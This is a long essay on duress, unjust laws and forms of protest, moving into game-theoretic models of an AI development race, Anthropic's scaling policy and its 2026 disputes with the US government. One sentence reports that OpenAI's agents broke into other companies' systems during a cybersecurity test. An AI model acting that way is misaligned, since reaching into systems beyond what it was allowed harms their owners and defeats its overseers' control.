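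Dražen Erdemović pleaded guilty, and the trial judges sentenced him to ten years in prison. They thought he had not proved that he acted under duress, meaning under an immediate threat of death or serious injury. On appeal, judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held by three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people.

Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah surveyed national laws on duress in a joint opinion at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). English law accepted duress as a complete defence to every crime except murder, attempted murder and, apparently, treason. Many European codes make no exception for murder, but several require that the harm done not exceed the harm threatened, which can also rule out the defence for killing. For example, three Norwegian policemen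 took part in an execution near the end of the Second World War because they would otherwise have been shot. A Norwegian court believed them but refused to find their actions lawful.

English judges gave two main reasons for excluding murder from the defence of duress. The first is that nobody may save himself by choosing to let an innocent person die instead. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that a man threatened this way "ought rather to die himself". The second is that if threats excused murder, a gang leader could protect his men from the law by terrorising them. McDonald and Vohrah thought this danger even greater in war, when commanders often threaten soldiers who hesitate.

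Neither reason fits the case perfectly. A soldier with a gun to his head may not care about a prison sentence years away, though a commander might be less willing to rely on threats if they gave his men no legal defence. The rest of the squad would have shot the prisoners anyway, so Erdemović was not choosing between his own life and the prisoners' lives.

Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, argued that duress can excuse any crime if it meets four conditions: the threat is to life or limb, there is no other adequate way to escape it, the act is not out of proportion to the threat, and the person did not bring the situation on himself. He thought a killer could hardly ever meet the third condition, since no judge can weigh one innocent life against another. But if the victims would die anyway, refusing would only add another death. In his view, the law should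 not demand "acts of martyrdom". He wanted a new trial to establish, among other things, whether Erdemović had known what kind of unit he was joining.

McDonald and Vohrah replied that judges can allow for duress by reducing the sentence. In 1998 a new panel did this. ICTY's *Drazen Erdemovic sentenced to 5 Years of imprisonment* (1998) records that the panel halved Erdemović's original sentence. IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, reported that the panel accepted he had faced a choice between killing and dying. Cassese had objected in advance that even a token sentence comes with a conviction, which implies that Erdemović should have acted differently.

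It matters whether Erdemović had a justification or only an excuse. If he was justified, a bystander could rightly have helped him by reloading his rifle, which hardly anyone would accept. If he had only an excuse, he did wrong, but few people in his position would have done better. Cassese's remark about martyrdom supports an excuse, while his comparison of the harms sounds more like a justification. The argument for an excuse is much more convincing. But other people consider an excuse afterwards, and a soldier deciding whether to shoot can't treat the likelihood of forgiveness as a reason to do it.

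Erdemović also testified that he later received an order to help kill about five hundred men held in a public building in Pilica. This time he refused, three comrades supported him, and he survived. As far as he knew, the men in the building died anyway. His experience suggests that the chance of surviving a refusal depends partly on whether anyone else refuses too.

### Unjust laws in a fairly just society

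Most unjust rules are very different from the order at Pilica. Suppose an elected government imposes a tax that falls unfairly on rural residents. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that they should normally pay it, because everyone has a duty to support reasonably just institutions. Any real constitution will sometimes produce unjust laws, since majorities make mistakes and favour themselves, and even a good constitution could not last if people obeyed only the laws they thought just. Rawls added a duty of civility, which requires people to tolerate some faults in their institutions and not to exploit every loophole.

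He set limits on this argument. The society must be nearly just, which excludes rule by gangsters, bandits and occupying armies. Over time, the burden of unjust laws should fall fairly evenly on different groups, so the argument is weak when addressed to a minority that has suffered for generations. And nobody has to accept the denial of basic liberties, whether their own or other people's.

Suppose the same government orders every school to report pupils whose parents have no residence permit, so that the police can deport the families. A school that doesn't report them will lose its licence. One head teacher thinks the order is wrong. Rawls gives her a reason to pay the rural tax but little reason to report the pupils, because the burden of this order falls on people who can't vote, and she would be imposing it on them rather than bearing it herself.

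### Exit, voice and open disobedience

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse, leaving it (exit) and trying to change it from within (voice). The head teacher could resign or protest. Officials listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and then they are no longer there to press for change.

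Hirschman was suspicious of people who stay to do good from inside. Some officials in President Johnson's administration opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and therefore ignore. Hirschman also noticed that the worse a policy becomes, the more important it can seem to stay and moderate it, so an official may never find a right time to resign. The head teacher could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, and telling a friend.

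She could also refuse to send the names while staying in her post. Martin Luther King Jr.'s *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), written after his arrest for defying a court order against civil rights marches, sets out conditions for openly breaking a law. Campaigners should first collect the facts to confirm there is an injustice, and then try to negotiate. In Birmingham, shopkeepers had promised to remove humiliating racial signs, but most stayed up. The campaigners then had to prepare themselves by asking whether they could take blows without hitting back and endure prison. King thought they should break the law only after these steps, and must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty".

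He did not think that every law a person dislikes is unjust. One of his tests for an unjust law was whether a majority forces a minority to obey a law that the majority doesn't follow itself. Another was whether the minority had been free to vote on the law.

A protester who accepts the penalty counters the suspicion that he is merely looking after himself. The marchers made sure that people noticed them, unlike a driver who speeds because he is late and hopes that nobody sees. Accepting the penalty also shows respect for law in general, and King mentioned Socrates as an early example. But this method depends on a public that can be shamed and a penalty the protester can survive. Kant's witness would have little chance of arousing anyone's conscience if the prince hanged him in private.

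### Five forms of protest

If she stays in her post, the head teacher has at least five options, given here in order of how far each departs from what the government expects of her.

She can send the names and protest to the minister, her union and the newspapers. This keeps the school open, and officials may take her more seriously because she has followed the rule. If the rule only made her fill in pointless forms, this would nearly always be the best choice. But here the police can deport the families while she waits for a reply. Her superiors may also learn that she never does more than object.

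She can comply and litigate. A court can strike down the rule for every school, and a judge may suspend it in the meantime. Courts also tend to prefer that people challenge a rule before breaking it. In 1967 the US Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of King and other Birmingham marchers because they had broken the order against marching without first asking a court to lift it. Two years later it overturned another marcher's conviction under the city's permit law, which it found unconstitutional. The marchers went to jail even though they had a good case. But if they had waited for the courts, they would probably have missed the Easter weekend. Litigation is also slow and expensive, and a loss may entrench the rule.

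She might instead comply minimally. If the rule covers only information that the school already holds, she can send what is in the files and stop asking new parents for their papers. This protects some families at little risk. But officials can close this loophole by rewriting the rule, perhaps more harshly, and people who disagree with her could use the same tactic on rules that she supports. Rawls's duty of civility counts against minimal compliance when the rule is merely unfair, but much less when strict compliance would destroy somebody's life. She also has to be honest that she is still sending some families' names.

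Open refusal is the only one of the five options that both keeps her from taking part and tells everyone why. If other head teachers join her, the government may not be able to close so many schools. Anthropic did something similar when it refused the Pentagon's demands, though it also filed lawsuits. The main objection is that she would not be the only one penalized. If the school closes, three hundred children lose their places, and the government may get the names elsewhere anyway. She has a stronger case for refusing if she can make the penalty fall on her instead of the pupils, for example by destroying the records herself and saying so.

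Finally, she can evade the rule in secret by sending a false list. Rawls called this conscientious evasion, to distinguish it from open refusal. It can save people when a public refusal would only alert the police, which is why those who hid Jews from the Nazis did not announce it. But secret evasion does not change the rule for other schools, and nobody can check her judgement or tell her apart from someone who evades a rule for her own benefit. In a country with working courts and newspapers, she should have a good reason for not using them, such as that the police would otherwise take a family tonight.

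### A test for a demand

Someone who receives a demand that threatens their survival can ask four questions about it. What does the rule make me do? To whom? Can anyone reverse it later? And may I still object? For four of the demands already discussed, the answers might be:

| Demand | What the person must do | To whom | Reversible? | Free to object? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every radio | Pay for tests it thinks pointless | Mainly itself | Yes | Yes |
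| Submit the newspaper to a censor | Withhold news | Readers | Partly | Only if the censor allows it |
| Report pupils' families | Expose them to deportation | Pupils and parents | Rarely | Yes |
| Give false evidence | Help destroy an innocent man | The man | No | No |

The first two questions matter most. If the rule mainly burdens the person who complies, survival is usually a good reason to follow it. If it requires them to seriously harm someone else, their survival may excuse them but seldom justifies the act. Jim's case is an exception because nineteen of the villagers would live, and all of them wanted him to accept.

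The other two questions help decide between forms of protest. A radio manufacturer loses only money by testing its radios while it argues, and it can stop if it wins. A head teacher can't call back a deported family, so she should seek a delay before she sends any names. If the rule also forbids objections, nobody can both comply and object, so compliance will look like agreement. An editor might therefore accept a censor only if she can print "passed by the censor" on the front page.

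People under threat tend to believe whatever makes complying easier, so it helps to ask the people the rule would harm these questions. Jim could see what the villagers wanted. The head teacher can talk to some of the parents before she decides, since they may know better than she does whether they would prefer a school that reports them or no school at all.

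## Rules that competitors accept only if all are bound

A company that fights a rule may welcome the same rule if it also binds its competitors. Suppose a radio manufacturer offers to test its radios only while the government inspects other firms. It is proposing a conditional constraint, a limit that a company accepts only if its rivals are bound too. If it tested its radios regardless of what other firms did, it would be adopting a unilateral constraint. Asking for a conditional constraint can look insincere, because a company that believes in testing could start without waiting for its rivals.

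In a 1973 essay about hockey helmets, Schelling explained why a player might go without a helmet yet vote for a rule requiring one. Few professional players wore helmets, even after a blow from a stick fractured Ted Green's skull in 1969. One player admitted that this was foolish, but said he went without because the others did, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. A player who wears one alone may see a little less and look a little timid, but if everyone wears one, nobody is at a disadvantage.

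Players sometimes protect themselves without a rule that binds everyone. Most National Hockey League players already wore helmets by the time the league made them compulsory in 1979, and the league exempted veterans.

Hobbes put the same condition in his second law of nature. A person should be willing to give up his right to everything "when others are so too", and should keep only as much liberty as he would allow them. If the others won't give up their right, he has no reason to give up his, since he would only make himself their prey. In the next chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes added that people must always want the laws of nature to be followed by everyone, but need to follow them only when it is safe. Someone who breaks them knowing that the others will keep them is seeking war. So anyone who uses Hobbes's excuse for waiting must want the rule, and must follow it once the others do.

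### A game with two developers

Suppose companies A and B are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each can be careful, spending months on testing and repairs before building its next model, or be fast. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by taking care. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by taking care. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when taking care would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the news site Axios applied the term to the AI industry in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gauthier's constrained maximizers could get 3 each if they recognised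 each other.

Now suppose a government imposes a penalty worth 2 on any developer that races. Racing against a careful rival now brings 2, and racing against one that also races brings −1. Care is better in both cases, so both developers choose it, get 3 each, and avoid the penalty. A developer that cares only about its own payoff should therefore support the penalty, as long as it also applies to its rival.

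If B is beyond the government's reach, B will go on racing. A will take care, because that gives it 0 rather than −1, but it would have had 1 without the rule. B's payoff rises from 1 to 4. By its own standards, A is therefore right to oppose a rule that binds only A and to campaign for the same rule binding both. Weak enforcement can also leave a developer better off racing. If inspectors catch a racing developer with probability *d*, the expected penalty is 2*d*, which exceeds the gain from racing only if *d* is above one half.

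These payoffs assume that a company does best by racing past a careful rival, but a careless developer might cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including itself. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff of racing against a careful rival from 4 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A now prefers care if B is careful, and racing if B races. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should take care if *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who catch the stag only if everyone stays at his post. Here the developers need good evidence about what the other is doing, which a trusted inspector could supply, rather than a penalty.

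### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams trying to be first to build a powerful AI system. Taking care slows a team down, but a disaster is more likely if the winner took less care. In the model, the danger grows with the number of teams and with their hostility to one another. Surprisingly, it also grows when teams know more about one another's progress.

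Each team in that model decides once, so nobody can react when a rival speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, where a firm's top speed is 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of what people know how to make safe, a disaster may end both firms' profits. In the simplest version, the model needs three more quantities:

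- α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow when it develops at top speed.
- β, which is smaller, is the rate at which they shrink when its rival does.
- λ is the rate at which disaster strikes while capabilities are ahead of safety.

If both firms race, each one's profits grow at α − β, but both face the risk λ. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), without risk. The second option is better for both if λ is above (1 − *g*)(α − β). A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. Slowing down is then better for it only if λ is above (1 − *g*)α.

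With α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at one half, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the risk is 0.3, both firms would rather race, and they would vote against a common rule. If it is 0.7, each will keep pace if the other does and race if the other races, as in the stag hunt. If it is 1.2, racing doesn't make sense for either firm, even if the other races. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective risk of 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once.

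So at intermediate risks, selfish firms can sustain restraint without a government by holding to the slower pace as long as all the others have, and racing permanently once anyone cheats. This works only if they notice cheating soon enough. A firm that hides its new models for a time *L* can build up a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts. If the slower pace *g* is half of full speed and models stay secret for six months, the lead is three months of full-speed progress.

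Openness therefore helps in this model, whereas it increased the danger in Armstrong's, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use information to retaliate. Armstrong's teams can use it only to work out how much care they can drop. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more plausible, since real developers revise their plans all the time. But their firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so everyone else may have good reason to want a common rule even when the firms would vote against one.

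Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule might achieve. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab bears only its share of the danger that its speed adds, but keeps the whole improvement in its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan asks how much a further month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. For *N* competing labs the answer is

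*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three labs, *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a rule that moves all the labs together, nobody gains a lead by speeding up, and the figure is just *r*. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay.

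| | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. Safety requirements are also less effective without a speed limit. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 per cent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026.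 The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't address speed, so in the model the race goes on as before.

The table is not a forecast. Gan took the 75 per cent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The comparison also assumes that safety research progresses steadily. If labs learned nothing while they waited, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

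In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't companies, but the result suggests that competitors who are behind will usually be the first to break a voluntary agreement.

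Competition can also encourage safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI to firms, which bear the cost when the AI is unsafe. Competition among those firms generally raises investment in safety because they will pay more for a safer product. This is reassuring about failures that customers notice and pay for, but less so about a catastrophe, since most of the people harmed would never have been customers.

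### What the last competitor owes the others

Suppose every developer but one has slowed down, and the last could race without anyone noticing. A penalty gives it no reason to hold back, but Hart suggested in 1955 that fairness does. On his account, when people restrict their own freedom under common rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Rawls developed this into a duty of fair play, which applies when a scheme is just, benefits everyone, requires some sacrifice from each, and works only if nearly everyone cooperates. A developer that secretly races benefits from the safety created by the others' restraint without contributing to it.

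Nozick replied with an example in which a neighbourhood sets up a public address system, and each of your 364 neighbours gives up a day to play records, tell stories and read the news. You have enjoyed listening at your window, but you would rather have had neither the entertainment nor the duty. Nozick thought you would not have to take your turn when your day came, because people can't create obligations by handing out benefits nobody asked for.

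Nozick's example is convincing about the neighbour, who has only received the benefit. Someone who signs up and listens every day has accepted it, and Rawls later limited the duty to people who voluntarily accept a scheme's benefits. A developer that signs a joint accord and then mentions it in its advertising has also accepted the benefit. A developer that refused from the beginning is more like the neighbour. But the neighbour harms nobody by staying indoors, whereas a racing developer endangers other people, who can object to that whether or not it ever gained from their restraint.

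Fair play also gives no reason to go first. Until others restrain themselves, there is nothing to take a free ride on.

### The call to pace the frontier

AI developers made this argument about themselves in 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they wanted Washington's help in building the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they were asking for mechanisms, not an immediate slowdown.

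Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. He had two worries. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, perhaps faster than people can understand them. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
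2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

The order makes sense in terms of the games, because outside evaluators reduce a developer's secrecy somewhat but barely slow it down, and they provide the evidence that everyone needs before relying on anyone else's restraint. Amodei also said he had thought a slowdown pointless in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gan's results depend on this assumption.

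*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They did not all endorse the same thing. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* adds that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, and that OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the essay with his own plan for an industry standards body. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, this body would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with all three, wrote that Amodei was right and suggested that rivals review one another's models.

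But Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they had built, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, withholding releases could make matters worse, because the public would be left with older models while each lab built up the kind of hidden lead that makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

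At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News gives the details in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers at or near the frontier would have to

- assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents;
- submit to tests and audits by the government or by bodies it licenses, with power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks;
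- admit independent evaluators;
- wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation;
- meet safety standards that rise with a model's capability, or stop training or deploying it.

He still rejected a general pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if every country paused. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The request is fair, because refusing to pause unless others do is very different from refusing even if they do. Anthropic itself had seemed closer to the first position in June, when it called for a coordinated worldwide pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before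 humans lose control* (2026).

### A promise that became conditional

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would stop training it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that promised less. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

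Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective July 2026) calls this a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix adds commitments that depend on what competitors do. These mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

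| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All that have or will soon have one can make such an argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary |
| One has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost | Try hard to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |
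| At least one close competitor is careless | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two commitments fit the games quite well. A developer with a long lead loses little by taking care, and one whose rivals are all careful should join them if it is in a stag hunt. But it may be unlikely that every rival is careful. If Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all of them do is 41 per cent. Two developers with the same clause could also wait for each other indefinitely. Anthropic's weakest promise, in the last row of the table, covers the kind of race that people fear most.

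By Hobbes's test, the company was entitled to make the change only if it had a reason that had arisen since it made the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, governments had moved slowly, and the company probably could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The company learned the first by trying. The others are weaker excuses, because in 2023 it had competitors and already expected to need governments at the higher levels. It hoped that governments would act in time but did not mention this in its promise.

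To its credit, Anthropic announced the change openly, before reaching the levels in question. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this is much better than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release, though he concludes that the company has basically given up hard commitments. Anthropic had loosened a commitment before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model under its third level of safeguards without having defined the fourth as fully as it had promised in 2023. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated.

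Semafor also quotes a board member who contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses stayed tied because his crew would refuse to untie him. Anthropic's board can amend the policy itself, so the company was never bound in that way, and people who relied on the promise were relying on the board's future judgement. Only a law or a contract with an outside party could have bound the company.

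### Whether competing feeds the race

Amodei justifies taking part at all by what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic hopes other companies will copy its methods if it builds AI carefully and still succeeds. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies soon become more interested in those practices. He admits this works best for the leading company, and that a leader also speeds up the field.

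Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain. He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to "race to the top", which draws others into both races, and that its "top" is far too low. Gan's figures give his view some support, since they show the chance of catastrophe rising from 53 to 75 per cent when a third identical lab joins two others.

Amodei can answer that Anthropic is not identical to the others, and that the risk would be greater without it. Some rivals have copied it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Altman matched the promise about evaluators on the day Amodei made it. These practices help with recruitment and reputation and don't slow development much. Mowshowitz reports that even the evaluators have had less than employee-like access in practice, because the labs want to protect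 their intellectual property. So the race to the top probably works for safeguards that bring the developer some benefit in return. A developer that slows down loses its lead, and Amodei now wants a law to cover that. It is much harder to know whether Anthropic's existence has reduced the risk overall, since nobody can observe the industry without it.

### Incumbents and cartels

A common rule can also benefit the companies that ask for it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of the essay, quotes an AI entrepreneur, Brivael Le Pogam, who argues that companies that can afford many lawyers would help write the rules and then shut everyone else out. He also says Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators themselves.

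This objection is serious, since established firms in many industries have used licensing to keep out newcomers. The reply is that the proposed law covers only developers at or near the frontier, and that a waiting period hurts the leader most. Other critics accused Anthropic of the opposite motive, wanting its rivals to wait while it catches up. The two accusations are hard to reconcile, since one assumes Anthropic is ahead and the other assumes it is behind. But a rule can keep today's leaders in place without anyone intending it, and testing requirements written around their methods might do that. One check is whether a company would still want the rule if it were in third place, or if its competitors had written the details.

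Even a company with selfish motives may be asking for a good rule. The hockey players are selfish too.

The objection that coordination is collusion is more serious, because the firms in a cartel face the same payoffs as the two developers. If we change "careful" to "charges a high price" and "fast" to "cuts its prices", the first table describes two firms that would both gain from agreeing to overcharge their customers. So the game can show that competitors would benefit from being bound together, but not that anyone else would. Hockey fans lose nothing when players wear helmets, but people who pay for AI systems lose something if all the developers agree to improve them more slowly, and they gain only if the danger is real and the delay reduces it.

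On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The case depends on whether they agreed. Lawfare, a website on law and security, explains that a company that pauses on its own raises little concern, because there is no agreement to challenge. It is riskier for all developers to promise to pause if any one of their models fails an audit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that such a promise might work like a joint restriction of output, but that companies would not violate antitrust law by pausing because the law requires it.

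This gives developers an honest reason to ask for legislation instead of agreeing among themselves. Legislation also partly addresses the worry about cartels, since a legislature can hear from customers and smaller firms, who would be excluded from a private meeting. Freedom Bunker reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta instead told the labs to police themselves, without a cartel or anyone's permission. That would be good advice if each developer could be careful alone without falling behind its competitors.

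### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, who would be like B when it is out of the government's reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that if only cautious parties stop, others will continue. It proposes that the United States and China make an agreement first, and predicts that together they could bring in nearly everyone else.

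How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months and each new generation of models requires a three-month wait. If each wait stopped all progress at American labs and Chinese labs kept their pace, the lead would be gone after three generations. The lead should shrink more slowly than that, because the proposed wait only prevents a new model from helping to build its successor, and engineers can keep working in the meantime. Chinese labs may also slow down to the extent that they learn from American models. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports to China, and Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

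A foreign rival may also have its own reasons to be careful. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, and if a disaster would ruin both, each has some interest in restraint whatever its politics. But it is difficult for each to verify that the other is complying. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* sets out the levels of cooperation Amodei has in mind, from a ban on plainly dangerous uses, through joint testing and limits on self-improvement, to a broad slowdown or pause. He thinks a broad slowdown or pause is unlikely soon because a country could cheat. The more modest agreements are worth having partly because they would show how well each side can check on the other.

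### Asking for a rule one does not follow

Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more in November. Critics called this hypocrisy. A company executive replied, "We called for pacing, not pausing," according to Freedom Bunker.

A hockey player who votes for a helmet rule but plays without a helmet is not a hypocrite, because he never said that a player should wear one when others don't. He would be a hypocrite if he sneered at other players for not wearing helmets, claimed to be wearing one already, or took his off after the rule had passed. Hobbes's two requirements suggest how to tell a sincere request for a rule from one made for convenience. A company that really wants a rule should push for it even when it might pass, accept a version that burdens the company itself, and meanwhile do whatever it can afford to do alone.

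Anthropic has done some of this. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than a hundred additional staff to areas such as safety and security. It also began testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next generation. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait it wants the law to impose on everyone, which is about what one would expect from a company that thinks restraint is valuable but puts it at a disadvantage. Some critics suspect that it missed its schedule and called the delay restraint. Outside evaluators could help settle this if they were free to publish what they found.

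Sacks raised a different objection, that Amodei has no business running Anthropic if he truly believes frontier AI could end humanity. The hockey example doesn't address this, because a player without a helmet risks his own head, while a developer that races risks other people's lives. Because everyone else is racing, stopping would be expensive and might achieve little, but that doesn't mean the people at risk have no complaint. Similarly, George's employer couldn't justify making weapons by pointing out that another laboratory makes them too.

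Amodei answers that he believes people can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would discover that he was wrong. Anthropic could address at least the second complaint without waiting for its competitors, by publishing what evidence would make it stop and naming someone outside the company to judge whether that evidence has appeared.

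## AI developers facing demands they opposed

Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous AI models. In 2026, before any such law existed, the US government made two demands that Anthropic thought were mistaken. In February the Pentagon told the company to drop two restrictions on how the military could use its model, Claude, and Anthropic refused. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic obeyed within hours.

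### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, already used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained on 26 February that Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon now wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. According to Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic would have been happy to continue under the old contract or let it end.

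Amodei thought mass surveillance was wrong even where it was legal. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but objected to them mainly because he thought current models were too unreliable to power them.

According to Amodei, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to name Anthropic a "supply chain risk" (a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries), and to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. The Pentagon was therefore unlikely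 to carry out both, but it could still carry out either. Amodei refused anyway, and offered to help the military move to another supplier.

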